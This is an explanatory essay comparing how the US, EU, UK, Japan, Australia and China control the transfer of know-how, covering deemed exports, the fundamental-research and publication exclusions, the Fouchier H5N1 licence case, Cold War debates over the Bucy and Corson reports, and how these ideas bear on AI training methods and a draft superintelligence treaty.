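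The announcement differs from Western rules in two ways. First, catch-all clauses elsewhere usually concern weapons, but this one requires a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if the exporter knows that they will substantially help rare-earth production abroad. Second, the announcement exempts technology that is already public, as Western rules do, but makes it an offence to publish controlled technology without a licence, so an engineer cannot free a process from control by posting it online.

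China's Ministry of Commerce suspended the announcement on 7 November 2025, in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the government extended it to 10 January 2027. The rules will return when the suspension ends unless Beijing acts.

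The suspension permits less than it seems to, because the older catalogue still bans the export of techniques for separating rare earths and for making neodymium magnets, among others. The suspension mostly pauses the controls on conversations inside China and the catch-all clause. Beijing has meanwhile looked for better ways to detect illegal transfers. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes a reporting system that the ministry set up in June 2026 for controlled strategic minerals. People can report illegal transfers of related technology, including transfers through joint research or employment, and those who give their names may receive a reward. Reporting is a sensible way to police conversations, since often only the people in the room know what anyone said.

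#### The Manus review

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its founders are Chinese, and it moved to Singapore in June 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it that December for about $2 billion. In January 2026 Chinese officials said they would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data leaving the country, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

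The review looked like a test of whether a start-up exports technology when its founders and engineers move abroad and then sell the company, but it did not settle the question. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, by the consultancy Trivium China, points out that the commission acted under the security review of foreign investment rather than export controls. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls the decision probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under that procedure.

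Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In August Manus said it would resume independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). The order separated the companies but could not take back whatever Meta's engineers had learned while the teams worked together. Investment review may have appealed to Beijing because it could at least undo the ownership. A licence requirement works best before the know-how moves, but Manus had already left for Singapore.

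China has since tightened that earlier stage. Rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, apply the catalogue and the export-control laws to technology that moves as part of an investment. According to Zhong Lun's review, this includes licensing, technical services and technology that an investor contributes in return for shares. A founder repeating Manus's move would probably have to deal with these rules first.

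### One week's training under each regime

Suppose a company spends a week teaching a visiting engineer how to make an item on the host country's dual-use list. The engineer is a Brazilian citizen who lives in Brazil. The know-how is unpublished and counts as required for the item's listed performance. All the teaching is face to face, the engineer takes no documents home, and nobody has any reason to suspect a weapons programme.

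| Where the training happens | What the rule looks at | Is a licence needed? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The visitor's most recent citizenship or permanent residence | Usually yes | The visitor has since become a Canadian citizen: usually no |
| European Union | Whether the know-how crosses the border, or a dangerous end use | No | The authorities warn of a weapons use, or the company e-mails the slides to Brazil afterwards |
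| United Kingdom | Whether the know-how crosses the border, or a weapons use abroad | No | The trainer knows of a weapons use. A university research visit might also need an ATAS certificate |
| Japan | Whether the visitor is a resident, and any strong foreign influence | Yes | The visitor has lived in Japan for six months and has no such influence: no |
| Australia | The visitor's citizenship or permanent residence | Yes | The visitor is American, British or from one of the 25 listed countries: no |
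| China | Whether a Chinese person or company is giving the know-how to a foreign one | Yes | The know-how is only in the older catalogue: unclear, because the test there is whether it leaves China |

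## What publication and fundamental research take out of control

The American company in that example would not have needed a licence if its know-how had been in a library book. The EAR do not control information that anyone can get, which includes most of what universities teach and discover.

### Outside the rules, or exempt from a licence

Information that is "not subject to the EAR" is outside the regulations, so nobody has to classify it or check who receives it. A licence exception, by contrast, applies to information that is still controlled. The distinction matters most for organisations on the Entity List. BIS considers that the list's licence requirements cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research, because the resulting information is not subject to the EAR. An American physicist may therefore send new results from such research to a listed university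 abroad, even if a supplier would need a licence to ship the university an ordinary oscilloscope.

Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, the US arms export rules (ITAR) do not control information in the public domain. They also let a US university show unclassified technical data to a foreign employee without a licence if the employee works full time, lives in the United States throughout the job and is not a national of a country under a US arms ban. The university must warn the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreigners. A visiting scholar on another university's payroll would not qualify.

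Other laws can still restrict information that falls outside the EAR. Sending public information to a country under sanctions may need a licence, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. The US bans on helping weapons programmes and on unlicensed defence services also apply.

### Published information, teaching and patents

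The current definition, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Public libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, open conferences and public websites all qualify. Copyright does not count as a restriction. But a doctoral thesis kept in a department's filing cabinet is not published, and BIS says that sending a copy to a colleague abroad may require a licence unless the research was fundamental.

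An invitation-only conference can still be open if the organisers choose attendees for their competence and any fee is reasonably related to costs. It is not open if they forbid note-taking. The country where it takes place makes no difference.

The definition also covers some information that is not yet public, such as a manuscript that a researcher sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers anywhere in the world, intending it to become public if the journal accepts it. The exclusion holds even if the journal rejects the paper. More generally, BIS says that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so publishing something is not itself an export that needs a licence.

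Two kinds of published material stay controlled. The first is encryption software, unless it is compiled code whose source code meets separate conditions. The second is files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame.

The EAR also exclude instruction in university catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories. BIS gives the example of a graduate course on designing and making very high-speed chips, taken by students from countries for which the subject would normally need a licence. The professor does not need one, even to discuss unpublished results from the laboratory. The exclusion does not cover a company's proprietary course on machine tools, though that course might also escape control if it were open to anyone at a price close to cost. A student can therefore learn at a university much the same material that a chip company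 would need a licence to teach them.

Published patents and patent applications are outside the EAR too. BIS reasons that anyone can read them, so controls could not restrict access. The exclusion covers only what the patent discloses, so an inventor who explains by phone how to make a patented process work in practice may be exporting technology that the exclusion does not cover.

### Fundamental research, and how a project loses the exclusion

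Most laboratory work depends on section 734.8, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The information must also be intended for publication. The test is therefore openness, regardless of how close the work is to practical use or whether a company or a university does it.

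Many sponsors want to review papers before publication. The exclusion still applies if the sponsor checks only that a paper won't spoil a patent application or reveal secrets the sponsor supplied, and if any patent check delays publication only temporarily. It does not apply if the sponsor is also deciding whether to keep the new results as trade secrets. BIS says this is true even if the sponsor would need the researcher's cooperation to keep them secret.

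Researchers can lose the exclusion by choosing to withhold material. If a scientist leaves a method out of a paper because it seems dangerous, the method becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the paper stays excluded. The scientist then has compliance obligations that a less careful colleague would avoid by publishing the method.

The EAR and the ITAR treat limits on foreign participants differently. Suppose the Defense Department funds a project on condition that it reviews papers for ninety days and approves any foreign national who joins. Under the EAR, the results remain outside control as long as the team obeys those conditions, and an export that breaks them becomes subject to the EAR as well as breaching the contract. Under the ITAR, federally funded research does not count as fundamental if specific access and dissemination controls apply to its results. Berkeley Lab applies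 the exclusion only if researchers have accepted no citizenship restrictions on the team, and SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that accepting foreign-national controls may void it. This is stricter than the EAR, but sensible advice for a scientist who may not know which rules apply. BIS says the EAR definition of fundamental research matches the one in NSDD-189, a presidential directive. As quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, the directive makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research.

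#### Equipment and borrowed secrets

The fundamental research exclusion covers information that comes out of the research, but not objects or controlled information that somebody brings in. BIS describes an open British and American study of the Marburg virus, in which the two universities may discuss methods and results without a licence but need one to send virus samples to Britain.

Results intended for publication are exempt because it makes little sense to require a licence for one reader when everyone will soon be able to read them. Publishing a paper does not give anyone a virus sample or a furnace, so controls on such objects still achieve something. So do controls on a sponsor's trade secrets, which nobody means to publish. If those secrets became exempt on entering a university, a company could release any design abroad without a licence by first lending it to a professor.

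Orr, a BIS biologist, wrote in *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations* that laboratories should judge before starting a project whether it might move from published research into controlled technology. If it does, the laboratory may need a licence before anyone shares with a foreign colleague the part that will not be published.

### The narrower arms rule

The ITAR call their version "public domain". The list in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34 Public domain* includes bookshops, libraries and patents, but it is narrower than the EAR definition. Conferences count only if they take place in the United States, fundamental research only if it is done at accredited American institutions of higher learning, and unlimited release in any other form only if the responsible government department has approved it. On a strict reading, this last condition excludes technical data that an engineer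 posts online without approval. The State Department proposed to revise the definition in *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), but the approval requirement was still there in February 2026.

The list also has no clause for manuscripts awaiting publication in a journal, and people can miss this. According to Export Law Blog, lawyers for the professor John Reece Roth argued at his trial that he had mistakenly thought his data were in the public domain because he was going to publish them.

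University guidance sometimes confuses the ITAR with the EAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* says that the research exclusion does not cover work done outside the United States or collaborations with listed parties. The first limit is in the ITAR but not the EAR, and the second conflicts with BIS's answer about the Entity List.

### One project from grant to conference talk

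Suppose a company pays an American university to develop a ceramic that stays strong at high temperatures. The professor is a US citizen and the doctoral student is a Chinese citizen on a visa. The subject is on the Commerce list, and exporting the technology to China would require a licence. The contract lets the company hold each draft paper for sixty days, solely to file patents and remove its own secrets, so the project starts out as fundamental research.

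| Day | Disclosure | Do the EAR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The professor describes early results in a catalogue course | No |
| 40 | The company sends its secret powder recipe for the team to use | Yes, and the student may not see it without a licence |
| 150 | Professor and student discuss their own measurements | No, they intend to publish them |
| 170 | The professor tells a visiting scientist from Shanghai about the measurements | No |
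| 200 | The company and the university agree to keep a new heating schedule secret, and the professor explains it further to the student | Yes, from the moment they agree |
| 230 | They drop the plan for secrecy, and the professor and student discuss the schedule again | No |
| 250 | The professor sends the manuscript to a journal in Berlin | No |
| 260 | The professor posts a ceramic sample to a co-author in Berlin | Yes, because the sample is an object. It may still need no licence |
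| 340 | The professor gives the talk at an open conference in Lisbon | No |
| 340, an hour later | A listener asks how the company makes its powder, and the professor answers | Yes |

Before the company sends anything on day 40, BIS expects it, as the sponsor, to classify its information and discuss with the university which foreign nationals will have access. The company could avoid this by allowing the university to publish the recipe, but it presumably won't.

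On day 170, BIS also advises the professor that they should probably assume someone in China will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value. So the government can think a conversation would be useful to a rival's military and still leave it free of export controls.

The decision on day 200 to keep the schedule secret is not retroactive, so the student, who may have discovered it, has done nothing wrong and still knows it. But the professor now needs a licence to explain refinements to the student, because the exclusion depends on what people intend to do with a result, and that can change while the same people are still working together.

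If the ceramic were for missiles and came under the ITAR, the Lisbon talk could still be outside the controls, because the ITAR treats the results of fundamental research at an accredited American university as public domain. That provision would not apply to a company engineer who gave the next talk about unpublished technical data.

### The bird flu paper

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) let a scientist send a controlled method to a foreign journal because it is intended for publication. The Dutch government took a stricter view under European law in 2012, when it required an export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript.

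Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out to learn whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could evolve to spread between people. People had caught the virus from birds, and it had killed more than half of those known to be infected. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form that passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. The team had combined genetic engineering with repeated infection of the animals. Its manuscript for the American journal *Science* explained each step, according to the fullest account of the case, Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017).

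The NIH consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in December unanimously recommended publishing without some of the methods and sharing the missing details only with people who needed them. Fouchier's team and a second one in the United States, which had done a similar experiment, reluctantly agreed. By agreeing, they lost the research exclusion. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reported that American and Dutch export controls took effect and that the scientists could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad. When the board met again in March 2012, its international experts could read the revised papers only under special licences, on paper copies that they had to return. The board also heard that legal and security obstacles made selective sharing impractical, which left a choice between publishing everything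 and publishing nothing. It recommended publishing everything, though a third of its members opposed releasing Fouchier's findings.

The Dutch government kept its restrictions after the US government lifted its own. *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported that highly pathogenic H5 viruses were on the EU control list, and that the Dutch health minister had told parliament on 7 March that sending the details outside the EU needed a permit. Slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, posted by the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe a licence as the only instrument the government thought it had. Fouchier held back his revised manuscript. He told reporters that *Science* would have a First Amendment right to print it once he formally submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this.

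Exporting without a licence carried up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. The government held a closed meeting of scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April, after which Fouchier applied for a licence under protest. Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted it on 27 April, and *Science* then published the paper.

#### What the courts decided

Erasmus continued to dispute that it had needed a licence. In court, Fouchier's lawyer relied on two exceptions in the EU's 2009 regulation, for technology "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". The lawyer argued that other scientists had already described the methods, and that the team wanted only to understand how the virus passes between mammals. Both exceptions also appear in the General Technology Note, which the Wassenaar states attach to their control lists. The note also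 exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application.

The District Court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation gives priority to non-proliferation. The study went beyond known methods by identifying the specific genetic changes needed, and the court took the journal's interest as a sign of novelty. It saw making an airborne virus as a practical goal. It also held that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic, because letting them do so would weaken states' duty under Resolution 1540 to counter the spread of biological weapons.

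The argument about novelty is too broad. Journals print new findings, so if novelty takes a paper out of the public domain, the exception protects almost nothing that a scientist would want to submit. The exception covers material that is already public, whereas the American exclusion also covers material that is about to become public.

The court had a stronger argument about basic research, because the European definition depends on the aim of the work, which must not be mainly "a specific practical aim or objective". Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity, pointed out in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had weakened his own case by sometimes calling the work fundamental and at other times saying it was aimed at preventing or treating bird flu. But most scientists who need grants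 describe their work in both ways, so a test of purpose will often deny them the exemption.

Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether the research was basic or whether publishing it needed a licence. It ruled that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received the licence he asked for and so had suffered no damage that a court could remedy and had no remaining legal interest.

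So no Dutch judgment now settles the question. Van der Bruggen understood the appeal ruling to mean that someone could bring a new case after being refused a licence, or instead of applying for one. Until then, he said, the common opinion was that researchers still had to apply. He also thought that publishing a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, though readers abroad might have it within minutes. That is doubtful for an online journal, since the regulation also covers electronic access from outside the EU.

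Enemark proposes a targeted export permit, under which a government would let a scientist send the full findings to named recipients. To allay suspicions of secret weapons work, the government would also send the findings and the list of recipients to the states party to the Biological Weapons Convention. The permit would give governments an option between censorship and full publication. It would depend on every recipient keeping the findings secret, and Enemark concedes that it would help scientists' careers less than a published paper would.

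### Publishing as a way out of control

The American rule would have spared Fouchier his court case, but it looks badly designed, because the holder of controlled information can end the control by publishing it. Under the EAR, a chip company that may not e-mail a secret recipe to an engineer in Shanghai may put it on its public website, where the engineer can read it. BIS accepts this. It tells researchers that the regulations "do not restrict your ability to publish information", and that people who would need a licence to share a result with one foreigner do not need one to make it public.

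The usual reply is that hardly any holder of controlled know-how would publish it. A company's recipe is worth money because competitors don't have it, so the company has a stronger reason to keep it secret than any the government could provide. An engineer who posted it without permission would break an employment contract and probably trade secret law. Other holders have different obligations. The EAR definition of "published" covers only unclassified information, research contracts can require government review before publication, and a secrecy order can keep a patent application off the public record.

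This is a good reply for industrial know-how, which makes up much of the control list. It is weaker for people who gain by publishing, such as academics, hobbyists who share gun designs, and AI companies that give away their model weights. BIS had to write an exception for the gun files because their owners wanted the world to have them. Fouchier was in the same position, since nobody had classified his work and no company stood to lose money if it appeared. Arms Control Law notes that US law at the time did not restrict scientists from posting such findings on the internet themselves.

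## The case for licensing know-how

The best-known argument for licensing know-how is that a rival state gains when companies teach it how to make things. This argument has little to do with papers like Fouchier's.

The argument comes from *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, led the task force that wrote it. Four subcommittees, made up mostly of people from companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. All four ranked design and manufacturing know-how first, ahead of finished products and applied research.

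The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently designed and built it. A country that bought a jet engine could therefore use it but learned little about how to make one. Teaching conveyed more, because the buyer's engineers could try something, work out what they had misunderstood and ask better questions. This could continue for several years, until they could do the work themselves. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology and found that the most effective were those in which the seller took the most active part.

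| Effect | Ways of transferring technology, most effective first | The task force's advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high technology | Control tightly |
| Middling | Process equipment with know-how; engineering documents; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; process equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Look at how much know-how passes |
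| Low | Licences without know-how; products without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Decontrol |

The members called the ranking "obviously arbitrary", and it rests on their experience, not on a study of what recipients later made. But four groups from different industries agreed closely, and people who had sold factories and training were well placed to judge.

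Bucy's task force concluded that the government was spending its time on the wrong exports. The licensing office received more than two hundred applications a day and seemed to give a product sale the same attention as a training contract. The task force wanted to "shorten drastically" the list that the Western allies kept through CoCom. It would have kept controls on products of direct military use and on "keystone" equipment, such as the one special machine needed to complete a production line, and removed them from most other products. The companies represented on the task force stood to gain from selling more products, which is a reason for some caution. But they also sold know-how, and the report would have made that harder.

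The task force also doubted that trade secrecy could replace government controls. In three of the four industries, some companies had sold Communist countries know-how that their competitors regarded as proprietary, in return for cash or exclusive access to a state-run market. Jet engines had seemed to be the exception until what the task force called "a recent incident".

### Why know-how might need a licence when goods do not

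Goods get used up or wear out, so a country that imports bearings for its missiles has to keep buying them, and the seller can stop supplying them. If the country learns to make bearings itself, it can make as many as it likes and improve them.

A seller also cannot take know-how back. If relations sour, a government can cut off spare parts and maintenance for a machine, but no government could recall the centrifuge know-how that A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan. The Defense Science Board called the release of know-how "an irreversible decision". For this reason it rejected the usual safeguards, in which a buyer promises to use a purchase only for civilian work and may also accept inspections. A buyer who learns a process for civilian work can also use it for military work.

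The argument also depends on time, because controls achieve little if the recipient is about to discover the process anyway. The task force thought controls could prolong a technological lead but not preserve it indefinitely. Where two countries were improving the same technology step by step, it expected the gap to narrow with or without controls, and it thought officials should approve a transfer once it was worth little to the recipient. Where the United States had made a conceptual leap, it thought they should refuse to share any of the key elements. A new leap is easier to protect because few people understand it. The task force expected controls to work best in fast-moving fields, where the leader may have replaced a technique by the time the recipient gets it.

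Finally, a licence requirement makes people ask the government before they start teaching. Otherwise, a manager can agree to train a foreign team without any official knowing. The task force worried in particular that American consultants working in Communist countries, and American institutes that trained those countries' citizens, might be breaking export law without knowing it. An application gives the government a record of who learned what and a chance to set conditions.

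This last step is in some tension with the fact that shared know-how cannot be taken back. If a promise about later use cannot protect know-how, a licence condition that consists of such a promise does little to protect it either. The useful conditions limit what the recipient learns. For example, BIS requires that a foreign worker have only the minimum technology the job needs.

### What the Soviet Union acquired

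In the 1980s supporters of tighter controls could cite a good deal of intelligence. A CIA report of April 1982, reprinted by the Library of Congress in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), described a Soviet national programme to buy, copy and steal Western technology. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding the small precision bearings used in missile guidance systems. The CIA judged that this let it produce good bearings in volume sooner than it could have done alone. But several other countries sold similar machines, and the CIA thought that Soviet machines could probably have done the job over a longer period, with an unusually high share of rejects. So the sale saved the Soviet Union time, as Bucy's argument would predict, though an American refusal might not have delayed it much.

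The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) used the Soviet programme's own figures to report that, by the early 1980s, Western documents and hardware were helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. Soviet officials estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years.

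This is good evidence that the Soviet Union wanted Western technology and gained from it, but much weaker evidence that licensing know-how would have helped. Soviet and allied intelligence services, which operated outside the licensing system, supplied about 90 per cent of the items that Moscow rated most significant. Exchange scientists and other open collectors supplied about 5 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of the most significant items were probably already under export controls, classification or some other government restriction. An earlier CIA estimate (1981) expressly did not address how to stop leaks, diversions and espionage.

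The 1985 findings are also in tension with the Bucy report. The Defense Department concluded that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting the know-how behind them, since Soviet engineers learned a lot by copying. They had copied an Intel microprocessor so faithfully that they kept the American part number. But officials expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, and they thought the Soviet weakness was in turning advanced devices into hardware that factories could mass-produce, the skill Bucy wanted to protect. The record also doesn't show how much years of American teaching would have helped Soviet chip plants, because Soviet collectors mostly obtained documents and machines instead.

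The evidence closest to today's deemed-export rule concerned visitors. The CIA's 1982 report described a Soviet scientist who got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives in the United States and "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons. In each of the previous two years, the CIA considered more than a third of the roughly 50 proposals under one academic exchange programme completely unacceptable. It based these judgements about risk on a visitor's field and background, and did not trace any particular weapon to a conversation in an American laboratory.

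Nobody could measure the total gain with much confidence. Soviet managers estimated that they saved about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, or some $2.2 billion at the Defense Department's exchange rate for research. The department warned that managers tended to inflate such figures, but it thought this estimate was conservative. The estimate covered only part of what the programme collected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* put the savings over the years at "far in excess of $100 billion".

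It is harder still to say what the controls prevented. About two-thirds of Soviet collection requests went unmet each year, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that Western countermeasures worked. That may be right, but the figure also reflects company security and counterintelligence, and some requests may have failed for reasons unrelated to any countermeasure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Pentagon studies estimated that the Soviet military would save another $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get what the controls denied it. This estimate isolates the effect of the controls, but it depends on guesses about what Soviet engineers would have done with the technology.

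### Does all teaching need a licence?

A physics degree gives a student an ability that no government can take back, and some graduates go on to build weapons. If that permanence were enough to justify a licence, governments would have to license universities to teach physics.

Supporters of licensing can reply that their argument fails if any of its steps is missing, so it does not cover textbook physics, which gives nobody a lead because students can learn it almost anywhere. The Defense Science Board wanted to leave widely available information uncontrolled. It thought that even active teaching transferred technology effectively only when the recipient had a clear goal, money, competent people and the industry to supply parts. Those conditions exclude most teaching, but not the training of a doctoral student who spends four years beside a professor learning techniques that nobody has written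 down. The board's task force wanted better control of advanced training for citizens of Communist countries.

The US exemptions for catalogue courses and fundamental research depend on openness, regardless of how much the student learns. Openness is a fair proxy for lead time, since know-how taught in a course that anyone can take will not provide a lead for long. But the exemptions also allow some transfers that Bucy's reasoning would stop.

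Another objection is that the argument, though sound, justifies controlling only a short list of technologies. Bucy would have agreed. His task force wanted to control only a few fast-moving technologies, but to control them more strictly than the government did. It would have kept the key elements of a breakthrough from neutral countries, and even from some allies.

The case for a longer list is that officials cannot always tell in advance which know-how will matter. The CIA warned in 1982 that Soviet visitors to small Western companies were after know-how whose military uses nobody had yet identified. The Reagan administration proposed to expand the list of militarily critical technologies, partly in response to such findings. The worry is reasonable, but a longer list worsens the problem Bucy started from, that officials have limited time and spend it on whatever cases reach them. His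 task force suggested that advisers from government and industry track how fast each technology was moving and update the list accordingly. That seems the better answer, though it would be demanding for officials. China's draft rules of October 2026 may be an attempt at something similar. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), they single out the leading models rather than AI in general.

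### Training methods and AI

The same argument now appears in debates about AI. Much of an AI company's know-how is in training models well: which data to use, in what order, and with which adjustments to the algorithm. These methods change quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a company using methods six months out of date needs about 1.7 times as much computing power for the same result. Methods that leak from a leading laboratory could therefore help a rival that is short of chips.

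Some of this know-how is openly for sale. Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) argues that American firms are selling training data to Chinese laboratories, and that the US government can use existing law to stop them. Bucy complained of much the same behaviour in 1976. Chinese developers also train models on the answers of American models, which International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes as a new challenge to US chip controls. The clearest case of irreversible transfer is the publication of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls have to work at some other point.

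Lead time may be shorter in AI than it was in jet engines. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that if laboratories kept their methods secret, outsiders would have to rely on the open-source community, which might be several months behind the leaders. Algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to guard, and others may rediscover them with little computing power. Scher cites a study that found that around half the innovations behind two major models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop. He concludes that secrecy would delay rival projects at first but would not provide continuing assurance that they had not caught up.

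A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI systems start to speed up AI research, because the lead might then grow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) puts this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, at the center of the US debate over technology controls.

### What the draft superintelligence treaty borrows

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it. The coalition would cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Better methods would gradually make the cap useless, so Article VIII also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored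 facilities, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted.

Deemed exports appear in the commentary on Article VIII, not in the treaty text. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could contain restricted research through existing legal frameworks and name three American ones: the deemed-export rule, the ITAR, and a 1951 law that lets the government put secrecy orders on patent applications. The draft takes from the deemed-export rule the principle that a government may regulate what one person tells another inside its own borders. Article VIII accordingly forbids states to assist or share prohibited research, including by teaching, supervising, hosting or publishing. An international body would decide which research is prohibited and which is only monitored, and would answer researchers' questions about the boundary,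 much as BIS classifies technology for exporters.

The rest goes well beyond export law. Suppose two American researchers in California want to test a more efficient way of training large models. The deemed-export rule does not apply to them, and they may run the experiment, discuss it and publish it. Under the draft, if the international body had classed the work as prohibited, they could not run the experiment, explain the idea to each other or publish it, and they could not apply for a licence. Inspectors might interview them and sit in their company's offices.

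The draft also differs from Bucy in purpose. He wanted to keep the United States ahead, while the draft would have the country give up its lead in AI so that nobody goes further. The draft therefore keeps the argument from irreversibility but drops the one about national lead time, and aims instead to preserve the time before anyone builds a dangerous system.

A closer American model is the Atomic Energy Act, which the draft also cites. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and note that it is unresolved whether the doctrine is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have ruled on the question if the government had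 not dropped its 1979 case to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

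## The case for leaving unclassified research and publication free

Scientists and civil-liberties lawyers have long argued, on both policy and legal grounds, that a government should leave research alone unless it is willing to classify it. The policy argument, set out most fully in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is that a country ahead in science stays ahead by moving quickly, which its scientists can do because they can talk to everyone. The legal argument is that a rule requiring permission to publish is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids those. Any government could accept the policy argument, though it depends on a judgement about who gains from exchange. The legal argument does not require that judgement, but it applies only in the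 United States.

### Conference papers and foreign visitors

Bucy's task force had worried mainly about companies, but by 1980 officials were applying export rules to scientific meetings. That February the Commerce Department warned the organisers of a California conference on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data, that talking to Soviet-bloc scientists there could be an unlicensed export. The organisers withdrew those scientists' invitations and made other foreign attendees promise not to pass on what they heard. The State Department asked universities to keep certain Chinese and Soviet visitors away from certain work. In 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California complained to three cabinet secretaries that rules written for industry did not fit teaching and research.

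Frank Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in January 1982 that scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union had mostly "not been reciprocal" and that Moscow used them in a centrally directed effort to gather military information. The National Academies quoted him in the introduction to their report. In August 1982 the Pentagon objected to unclassified papers shortly before an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew about a hundred of them.

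### Security by accomplishment

The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored the National Academies' study. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired the panel, and its report is usually called the Corson report.

The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, and that some exchange visitors had worked for Soviet intelligence. But it found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to that transfer. The Soviet acquisition programme's own figures, which the Pentagon published three years later, support this.

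The panel weighed that small leak against the harm controls would do to American science. Researchers need to see findings from other fields and have critics anywhere in the world check their work. Universities also train engineers through research, so restricting it reduces the supply of people who build new weapons and products. And secrecy would not last, because someone determined to get the information who failed at a university could try a company or another country. The panel concluded that "security by accomplishment" had much to recommend it over security by secrecy.

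This reasoning depended partly on who the rival was. The panel doubted that the Soviet Union could get significant direct military benefits from open science in the near term, but a rival with better factories might be able to.

The panel did not want everything open. It recommended no restriction on any area of university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

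- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Bucy would probably have agreed with most of this list. His group and the panel both thought fast-moving production know-how was worth protecting for as long as the lead lasted. They disagreed about where that know-how was, and the panel thought little of it was at universities.

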